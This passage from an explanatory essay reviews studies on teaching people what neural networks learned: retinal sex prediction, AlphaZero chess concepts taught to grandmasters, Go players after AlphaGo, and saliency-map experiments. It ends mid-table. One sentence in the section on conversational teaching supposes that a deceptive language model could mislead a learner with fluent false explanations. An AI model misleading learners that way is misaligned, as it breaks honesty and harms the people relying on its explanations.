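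The network's AUC was 0.658 on the ODIR test photographs (95% confidence interval 0.611 to 0.704) and 0.728 on the Vancouver photographs (0.667 to 0.789). Others get similar results from so little data. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, reached an AUC of 0.72 by combining ten networks whose median AUC was 0.69.

The control network, trained on shuffled sex labels, had AUCs of 0.480 and 0.422 on the two test sets. Delavari and colleagues describe both as close to chance, but the confidence interval for the second, 0.351 to 0.495, lies entirely below 0.5. A network that memorises random labels may happen to learn a real sign of sex and link it to the wrong sex. Training several control networks would have shown how much this can change the AUC. In both test sets, the AUC of the network trained on the correct labels was further from 0.5 than the control's.

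For the second phase, the researchers made heatmaps by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels, and to some extent the fovea. They are weak evidence about the network, because such maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. The vessels and the edge of the disc are also among the sharpest outlines in a retinal photograph, so the method might have highlighted them whatever the network had learned. A simple check would have been to make the same heatmaps for the control network.

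They also used feature visualisation, starting from real photographs and changing the pixels to raise the "male" or "female" score. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their discs had sharper edges. The disc faded in the "female" versions. The researchers chose the settings that gave the most interpretable pictures, and acknowledge that this phase is subjective.

They drew two general ideas from the pictures, that vessels are more prominent in men and that the optic disc is too. They turned these into 14 hypotheses about men's eyes that they could measure:

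- The disc is larger and brighter, has a sharper edge, and has a darker ring around it (four hypotheses).
- Vessels cover more of the whole photograph, of each of its four quarters, and of the macula (six hypotheses).
- The vessel-free zone at the fovea is smaller (one hypothesis).
- The vessel network has more nodes, more branches and a greater total length (three hypotheses).

A node is a point where vessels meet or end, and a branch is a stretch of vessel between nodes.

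### Testing each hypothesis twice

The researchers used software to outline the disc and mark the fovea under an ophthalmologist's supervision. They traced the vessels with a second neural network. Photographs can show the retina at different magnifications, so the researchers divided the disc's area by the squared distance between the disc and the fovea. For example, a disc of 11,000 pixels that is 320 pixels from the fovea has a normalised area of 11,000 / 320² = 0.107. They describe no such correction for the total length of the vessels.

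They then tested the hypotheses by comparing men's and women's eyes in 100 new photographs, and used another 400 to retest those that passed. The table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the men's and women's averages divided by the standard deviation. It includes every measurement with a p-value below 0.05 in the first test.

| Measurement | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
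|---|---|---|---|
| Number of branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Disc area | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearer the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearer the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
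| Vessel coverage, macula | 0.39 | Not reported | – |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

The article says that nine hypotheses passed the first test, but its table of results has ten p-values below 0.05. The text and the tables also differ on which nine went forward. The text lists coverage of the macula, but the table for the second test lists coverage of the whole photograph instead. This has little effect on the five confirmed features, but it leaves the result for the macula unknown.

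Testing many hypotheses at once produces some false positives. If none of the 14 differences were real, an average of about 0.7 would still pass a 5% test. For the second test, the researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the nine p-values and multiplies the smallest by 9/1, the next by 9/2, and so on. The p-value for branches, the second smallest, rises from about 0.0035 to 0.0157, which is still below 0.05.

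Two of the five only just passed, with corrected p-values of 0.045 for total length and 0.048 for coverage of the upper quarter. The published values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. That is defensible because each hypothesis specified a direction in advance. But two-sided tests would double the values, and only nodes, branches and the darker ring would then have passed the second test.

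The 500 photographs in the two tests came from 367 patients, so some patients contributed more than one. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent produces p-values that are too small. This matters most for the two features near the significance limit.

### Why the effects shrank

The effect size for the number of branches fell from 1.07 in the first set to 0.27 in the second. Men averaged 379 branches and women 329 in the first set, compared with 351 and 335 in the second. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one male and one female eye who always picked the one with more branches as male would be right about 78% of the time in the first set and 58% in the second.

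Some shrinkage was inevitable because, with 100 photographs, an effect has to measure at least 0.33 to pass the first test. The five confirmed effects measured only 0.19 to 0.30 in the larger set. If those are their true sizes, each passed only because the first sample happened to exaggerate it. Delavari and colleagues made the first set small on purpose so that only the largest effects would pass, along with some false positives. As a result, a true effect of 0.25 has only about a one in three chance of passing, so some of the rejected differences may be real.

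Selection probably doesn't explain all of the drop for branches. The difference of 0.80 between the two estimates is more than three times its standard error, if we treat the photographs as independent. The patients or the photographs in the two sets may have differed in some other way. Testing photographs from another hospital would help settle this, since both sets came from the Vancouver hospital that had supplied a third of the photographs for the network.

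The two tests also do not show that the network uses the five features. To check this, the researchers could have tested whether its "male" score rises with the number of branches among people of the same sex, or altered only the ring around the disc in the images and run the network again. The confirmed features are findings about retinas that the researchers reached with the network's help.

### Teaching the features to people

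Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Before and after the training, each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male one without feedback. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then 50 practice pairs with feedback.

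| Average accuracy | Ophthalmologists | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During the 50 practice pairs | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Both groups improved by about 14 percentage points, and experience with retinas made no difference, much as in the study of chick sexing. General skill at recognising unfamiliar objects did not predict who improved most.

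The spread of the scores is also consistent with everyone having learned roughly the same rule. If people guessed on 100 pairs, their scores should have a standard deviation of 5 points. Before training, the standard deviations were 6.5 for ophthalmologists and 8.0 for novices, as though some people had consistently followed a hunch that happened to be right or wrong. After training, they were 4.0 and 3.7, no more than luck alone would produce.

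### How much of the signal people acquired

We can compare these scores directly with the network's AUC, because the AUC is the network's accuracy at picking the male eye from a random pair. An accuracy of 65.9% on pairs therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.659.

The next table shows how far above chance (0.5) the ophthalmologists scored, as a percentage of how far above chance the AUCs of three networks were. One of the networks was tested on two sets of photographs. For example, the ophthalmologists scored 0.159 above chance and Delavari's network scored 0.228 above it on Vancouver photographs, which gives 70%.

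| Network | AUC | Ophthalmologists' share of the distance above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Delavari's, on ODIR photographs | 0.658 | 101% |
| Delavari's, on Vancouver photographs | 0.728 | 70% |
| Munk's, on a mixed clinical population | 0.80 | 53% |
| Poplin's | 0.97 | 34% |

Delavari and colleagues emphasise that people did about as well as the network, and they consider this consistent with people having learned everything extracted from it. But similar scores don't show that people and the network were right about the same pairs, so comparing their answers pair by pair would have been a better test. If the participants' photographs came from Vancouver, the higher AUC of 0.728 is also the fairer comparison.

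People got about a third of the way from chance to the 0.97 AUC of Poplin's network, or 30% if we count only their improvement since the first test. Most of the loss occurred before any teaching, because the small network got only about half of the way to 0.97. People got 70% of the way from chance to the small network's AUC. The share also depends on the scale, because the last few points of AUC require much more information than the first few. If we convert the AUCs into the distance between two bell curves, people got only about 22% of the way. These shares are rough because Poplin's network was tested on different photographs.

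İpek Oruç, who led the study, takes the gap as a sign that there are more differences to find, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. That is likely, given how well larger networks do. But people may also fail to see or combine the differences they have been taught, and finding more differences would not fix that.

### The lesson or the practice

The training combined a lesson about the five features with 50 practice pairs, and no group did only the practice. People can learn from feedback without any explanation, as Ludwig and Mullainathan's volunteers did with altered faces. The improvement therefore does not prove that people learned anything from the features.

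A calculation from the confirmed effects supports this worry. If the five features were independent and normally distributed, someone who measured them exactly and combined them optimally would pick the male eye in about 65% of pairs. But nodes, branches and total length largely measure the same thing. With only three features (nodes, coverage of the upper quarter, and the ring), the figure is about 62%. The participants reached 66% judging by eye.

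They may have picked up other signs during the practice, or the photographs in the teaching test may have shown larger differences than the 400 in the second test. People may also see vessels more reliably than the tracing software does, in which case the measured effects would understate the visible ones.

The practice scores suggest that the lesson helped. Novices averaged 80.2% over the 50 pairs. If they had started at 52% and improved steadily, they would have had to finish at an impossible 108% to reach that average, so they must have been well above chance early on. The lesson is the obvious explanation, but the practice pairs may have been unusually easy, since the novices' accuracy fell by 14 points in the test that followed.

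A group that received only practice would have made it possible to tell these explanations apart. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans) used a design of this kind to study whether people without medical training can learn the overall look of an abnormal breast X-ray. Its 15 participants completed nine training sessions. For the retina, a stricter comparison would use a group that received the same practice after a lesson on features that had failed the second test.

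### An earlier teaching test with a weaker result

Dieck and colleagues had already tried to teach people this task in 2020. Their network correctly classified 82.9% of photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and found that the area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of them and the centre of the macula in about half.

The researchers could not find a difference between the sexes in the macula. They marked the position and size of the fovea and the optic disc in 15,000 photographs, but a formula based on these measurements hardly separated men from women. For the area around the disc, they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angle between the main vessels differed between men and women. They then confirmed that this angle is correlated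 with sex.

They also tested whether their network relies on a pattern that men might lack. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might create a pattern in the light-sensitive cells. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so cannot have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it does not seem to rely on the pattern.

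Dieck and colleagues then put a quiz online, with a tutorial on visible signs such as the vessel angle, 50 practice photographs with feedback, and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, which is better than chance but only 12% of the way from chance to the network's accuracy. The best participants reached around 70%. According to the University of Bonn's *Fundus2Sex* page, the quiz was partly a test of whether earlier experience with such images helps people, as it helps neural networks. Ophthalmologists again did no better than other participants.

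Judging one photograph at a time is harder than choosing between two, but this explains little of the gap between the studies. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 54% accuracy on single photographs corresponds to about 56% on pairs, which is still ten points below the accuracy of Delavari's participants.

Participants in the quiz had a tutorial and 50 practice photographs with feedback and still learned little, which suggests that 50 examples are not generally enough to teach this task. That makes it more plausible that Delavari's lesson contributed. The comparison is loose, however, because the photographs differed, single photographs may be harder to learn from than pairs, and people who take an online quiz may pay less attention.

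### Do the five features hold up elsewhere?

No published study appears to have repeated Delavari's teaching test, but other measurements of healthy eyes provide evidence about the features. The darker ring in men has the best support. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that earlier work by the same group on young adults found more green and blue light around the disc in women's retinal photographs than in men's, a difference that would make men's rings darker.

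Yamashita and colleagues (2020), to whom Dieck and colleagues were replying, started from features that ophthalmologists already knew. They combined colour, the shape of the disc and the course of the arteries, and reached an AUC of 0.78, well above the 0.65 reached with the five features from Delavari's network. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on a single dataset without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be false positives.

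The evidence on vessels is mixed. Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, measured the retinas of 6,843 people with no recorded disease. Men's vessels had a slightly higher fractal dimension, a measure of branching complexity, which fits the larger numbers of nodes and branches. But men's vessels were also narrower on average, by 0.75 pixels out of about 40, which conflicts with the thick tubes in the "male" visualisations. The optic disc hardly differed between the sexes, which is consistent with the disc hypothesis failing the second test.

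*Population-Based Normative Reference for Retinal Microvascular Atlas* (Yusufu, Vingrys and colleagues, 2025) reports retinal vessel measurements from 10,151 healthy people, also from the UK Biobank. The average fractal dimension of the arteries was 1.53 in both sexes. For veins it was 1.57 in men and 1.56 in women, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each. That difference of 0.01, a third of a standard deviation, would be close to Delavari's confirmed effects, but because the averages are rounded to two decimals, the actual difference could be much smaller or larger.

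A hypothesis that failed may still be partly true. Delavari and colleagues found no difference between women and men in the vessel-free zone. They estimated the zone from ordinary photographs as the largest circle around the fovea without a visible vessel. *Exploring the impact of age and gender on retinal and choroidal thickness* found a larger zone in women, but only at ages 40–50 and 60–70. A difference confined to certain ages could easily disappear in an average over all adults.

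### Diabetic eyes

The same laboratory has since applied the first two phases to eyes damaged by diabetes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. A network first trained on everyday pictures reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75.

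The heatmaps looked different from those for healthy eyes. They highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetic women may be more prone to macular swelling, and diabetic men to the advanced form of the disease in which new vessels grow. They have not yet tested this hypothesis on new patients.

The heatmaps were made with the same method as before and showed the evidence for the class that the network had predicted. All the examples were correctly classified, so women's eyes had "female" maps and men's eyes had "male" maps. The network might therefore use the macula as "female" evidence and the area around the disc as "male" evidence in every eye, even if the disease affects the same places in women and men. Making both maps for each eye would test this explanation. Testing the medical hypothesis requires counting cases of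 macular swelling and new vessel growth in men and women with diabetes.

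## Teaching experts what a network found, in the AlphaZero chess study

Researchers have tried to teach chess experts a network's ideas without putting them into words, unlike the written list of features that the ophthalmologists got in the retina study. The network is part of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network's hidden layers for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess.

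Part of AlphaZero works much like an image classifier. Its network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the policy, as a classifier does for each class. A separate output estimates who is winning. To choose a move, the program combines the network with a tree search, which tries out moves and replies and compares the resulting positions.

Chess suits this kind of study because programs play it better than any person. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compares players by Elo rating, which is calculated from results against other rated players. The best human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2851, while the program Stockfish 16 is rated above 3550. Carlsen would have to play about 1,000 games against it to have a chance of winning one. When a grandmaster and a program this strong prefer different moves, the grandmaster is probably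 wrong.

Much of what AlphaZero learned is already familiar to human players, so a search for new ideas has to filter out the known ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had appeared in its network during training, although it had never seen a human game.

### From a line of play to a concept vector

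Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. (A player rated 75 points higher should score about 61% in a match.) AlphaZero learned the differences between the two versions late, so they are more likely to be advanced ideas.

For each position, the tree search provides the line of play that AlphaZero considers best and poorer lines that it rejected. The researchers assume that some concept is more strongly present along the best line. They represent it as a concept vector v and look for the simplest one that separates the two lines:

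minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ is its activations after t moves of a poorer one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, as in a sparse linear layer. A vector of zeros is useless but meets every condition in the formula as written, so a program has to require some positive difference between the two sides. The example below uses a layer of three neurons and requires a difference of at least 1.

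| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line, step 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Poorer line, step 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best line, step 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Poorer line, step 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Neuron 1 separates the lines only at step 1, and neuron 2 is lower along the best line at that step. Neuron 3 is higher by 2 along the best line at both steps, so the smallest vector that works is (0, 0, 0.5).

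A real layer has thousands of neurons, so many vectors can separate one pair of lines. Schut and colleagues narrow the choice by adding worse lines that branch off the best one at later moves. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally.

The researchers searched layers 19 and 23, where the network's activations spanned more independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, they were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers chose these layers because the extra directions might hold ideas missing from human play.

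Findings from a different chess network give some support for looking in late layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its later layers with only 50–65%. This does not prove that the later layers contain concepts unfamiliar to humans, since a familiar concept may be stored there in a form that is harder to read.

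### Teaching a weaker network first

Most of the vectors found this way are useless to a learner. Some describe only a single position. The researchers therefore tested each concept on a weaker network before showing any to people.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers first collected its prototypes, other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's best line from a poorer one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that the student knew chess but not this concept. They then trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. If the prototypes share an idea, practice on some should help with the others. Filtering for teachability removed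 97.6% of the concepts.

For concepts that passed, going through a small set of prototypes 50 times improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play would have. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

But the students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than the students who had practised on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been better chess lessons in general, so improvement on them, by a student or a grandmaster, does not show that the learner acquired one particular concept.

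### Removing what human games already contain

A teachable concept may still be old news to a grandmaster. To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in the activations from human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from an equal number of directions of each kind:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

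Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction rebuilds only (3, 0), leaving an error of 4. AlphaZero's direction rebuilds (0, 4), leaving an error of 3, so the novelty is 4 − 3 = 1. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they tried.

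This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score compares games, but people may know things that they seldom play. A grandmaster might understand a long-term sacrifice but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The filter also accepts any positive difference, however small. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a new concept may be closely related to several old ones.

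### The test on four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. First, they solved four puzzles per concept, each a prototype position in which they had to find AlphaZero's move. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero would play. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

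| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal article gives the last score as 7 of 15 (47%), but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the lesson, which could be due to a lucky guess. Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 (about 46%) afterwards.

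Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and an average of 0.85, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which makes luck harder to rule out. A cruder check also leaves some room for luck, since at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Some real improvement is likely, but the data are limited.

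### Other reasons the scores could have risen

Even if the grandmasters really improved, the concepts may not be the cause. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much they would have improved by studying AlphaZero's lines in other positions. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. That is reasonable, but one grandmaster solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so a hint about what kind of answer to expect could still have helped.

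The study compared teaching weaker networks with prototypes to teaching them with random positions, but it made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Half of the grandmasters could have studied prototypes while the other half studied equally surprising positions that did not share a concept. Since so few world champions were available, each player could instead have taken the second test on some concepts without a lesson on them.

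Schut and colleagues also did not match the puzzles for difficulty. They divided them at random between the two tests, which prevents deliberate bias but can still make one test easier by chance. With only four puzzles per concept in each test, one unusually easy puzzle can raise a score by 25 percentage points. They report no later test, so the improvement may have faded within days, and they do not report whether the players' results in real games improved.

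A correct answer here means the move AlphaZero would play. Because AlphaZero's moves are usually better than a grandmaster's, learning to copy them is nearly the same as learning to play well. For the algorithm that predicts judges' decisions, learning to copy the machine was quite different from learning to do the task.

### A concept one grandmaster learned

One concept involves a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice much later. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

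In one of the practice puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour draws forward a pawn that had been protecting Black's king, though it seems to waste time. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together. White now has the better game because Black's king is exposed, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

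In another, quite different-looking puzzle for this concept, White makes a modest queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of its king. Players normally avoid such a push because it leaves the king less safe, but here it gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed to respond. The grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural".

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them used together in positions like these. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate particular ideas with particular kinds of position, a habit AlphaZero doesn't have.

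There was no improvement on five concepts. Schut and colleagues mention possible reasons for the uneven results, including differences in puzzle difficulty, concepts that are harder to teach, and overthinking. Some ideas remained difficult even after the grandmasters had seen the answer. One described an AlphaZero solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

Another concept shows why such ideas are hard to absorb. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue with a rook capture next to the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues summarise the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies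 it. A player who remembered only the label would not know when to attack and when to regroup.

### Learning without a stated rule

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's continuations, without a name or description for any concept, and had to work out what the examples had in common. Chess coaches often teach this way, by setting puzzles on one theme. The researchers supplied the descriptions above, and they admit that these may miss part of each concept.

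To understand the concepts better, the researchers also built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones people had already labelled. The graph linked the concept with the quiet moves and sacrifices to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to "recapture". These links offer clues but are far from a rule that one player could explain to another.

Teaching by example avoids the risk of misnaming a concept, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because researchers can't tell from a correct answer which idea the player used. In the retina study, a researcher could ask whether people were counting vessel branches, but the chess study has no agreed description to compare with the players' own accounts. Even if a grandmaster has learned the concept, their students may still need the puzzles to learn it.

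### Go players after AlphaGo

Players have also been learning from strong programs on their own, on a far larger scale. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that one of AlphaGo's moves became famous because the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

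Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best alternative. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

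Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence never seen before. Before the programs appeared, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

Memorising the program's favourite moves cannot explain all of the improvement. It remained when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's choice. It also extended to moves 21 to 50, where players can no longer rely on memory because the sequence is new in 99% of games by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. So they had probably learned something general, although nobody had extracted a concept for them.

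Go players seem to have needed access to a program's analysis to learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change in their moves after AlphaGo's debut, when they could see only its games. Their moves improved after the release of open-source programs and analysis tools, which let them explore alternatives in any position.

A comparison with players who lacked access to the new Go programs makes it more plausible that the programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have affected the soldiers' play in other ways, for example by leaving less time for practice, but the comparison is still better evidence than a change over time alone.

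### Why top chess players gained less

Neural networks had no such visible effect on elite chess. Bilalić and colleagues examined over 11.6 million moves from games of the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors between 1985 and 2021. The top players improved gradually, and their accuracy rose with the strength of the best available program, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence of learning, because two things that increase over the decades will often correlate. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The researchers found no jump among the top players after neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s, and their play got worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and the pandemic.

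Carlsen credits AlphaZero with changing his style, and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. But the measured quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was slightly lower than in the early 2010s.

Chess players had less to gain from the new programs than Go players did. Ordinary chess programs had overtaken humans by the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new ones added less than 30 Elo points to an advantage of about 700. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo's generation was far weaker than professionals, so the new programs were the first that professionals could learn much from. Humans are still far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* rates AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, at 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900.

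The AlphaZero study had no control group, so it does not show whether puzzles chosen with concept vectors teach the four grandmasters more than the same hours spent with a chess program. This matters more because Go professionals improved by using ordinary analysis tools, and the grandmasters had used such tools for years.

### A model that teaches in conversation

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against it to see why their solutions fail. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that a language model should teach its own concepts in conversation. The model would track what the learner knows, offer explanations without being asked, and set quizzes to find gaps.

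Their chess example is an imagined version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play, and designs puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. Since existing words may not fit the concept being taught, the model could learn a new one, such as "super_chess_37", which it and the player then use in their conversation.

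Kim and colleagues suggest testing the learner by showing them new positions, asking whether the concept applies, and comparing their answers with the model's. If nobody can read the concept directly from the model, they would measure the learner's performance on the task instead, for instance by checking whether a player's Elo rating rises.

A conversational teacher could still teach the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior, much as native speakers cannot state the grammar they use. A fluent explanation may therefore be false, and a deceptive model could mislead the learner. Experiments would also be hard to repeat, because the learner's answers change the model's next response. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development, but the final test needs human learners.

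The proposal's examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no trial. Chess would be convenient for testing the proposal because the prototype puzzles from the AlphaZero study are public. One group could study the puzzles with fixed solutions, as the grandmasters did, while another discussed them with a model for the same length of time. Players below world-champion level would be enough for this comparison, and there are many more of them.

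## Measuring whether users learn from explanations

The ophthalmologists and the grandmasters both did better after training, but neither study had a control group that practised without the lesson. Other experiments have included such a group, mostly with volunteers who were new to the subject. Some tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output, and others tested whether they help people do the task themselves.

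### How to design a learning test

Participants first classify some cases without help, which measures what they already know. They then study training cases with explanations. Finally, they classify new cases without explanations, which gives their unaided accuracy.

The final cases have to be new because people may remember the old ones. Taking the explanations away matters because they can contain the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an attribution method whose maps encode only the network's prediction. Anyone who saw the maps during the test could predict the network's output perfectly without knowing how it works. The fuzzy explainer's codewords came close to this.

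The test also needs control groups. Suppose researchers teach volunteers to tell two kinds of leaf apart, and assign them at random to three groups that see the same leaves:

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only, without the right answers | 52% | 54% | 2 points |
| Labels only | 52% | 66% | 14 points |
| Labels and explanations | 52% | 70% | 18 points |

Comparing the last group with the labels-only group shows that explanations added just 4 of the 18 points. The practice-only group gained 2 points from getting used to the task. Researchers who tested only the last group might credit the explanations with all 18 points.

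People may also try harder when they have something extra to look at. To check for this, researchers can give another group uninformative explanations. Colin's team used maps that highlight the conspicuous parts of a picture and are made without using the network.

Detecting small differences requires large groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, researchers need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the 5% level. For a 2-point difference, they need about 250 per group.

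### A measure of knowledge extraction

The 2026 measure of knowledge extraction by Kenny and colleagues, a person's average score on a later task, reads in full:

M(ξ) = E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ = Teach(H | AI, ξ)

Teach stands for the whole lesson, in which the system AI and its explanation ξ turn the learner H into H⁺. The score φ could be a medical student's accuracy at diagnosis after an AI system has taught them with rules.

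The formula does not subtract what people already knew. In the leaf example, M is 70% with explanations and 66% with labels only, and we need both numbers to see what the explanations added. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average at the start, but an initial test can still reveal a chance difference between them.

Under the definition, researchers can choose the task and when to give it. They could ask users to predict the network's output or to identify the true class, and they could do so a minute or a month after the lesson.

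### Learning to predict a network

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 in each of three experiments. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different attribution method. A seventh saw the uninformative maps, and an eighth saw no maps. Everyone studied five pictures along with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. They did this three times. People could look back at earlier examples during the tests, so that their scores would depend less on memory.

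The experiments used different pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves. The network had learned from biased photographs and sorted them by background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers chose pictures so that the network misclassified half of them. Someone who named the right animal every time would have predicted the network's answers no better than chance.

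The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three tests. A dagger marks scores significantly above those of the group without maps.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency map | 65.6% | 84.8% † | 60.0% |
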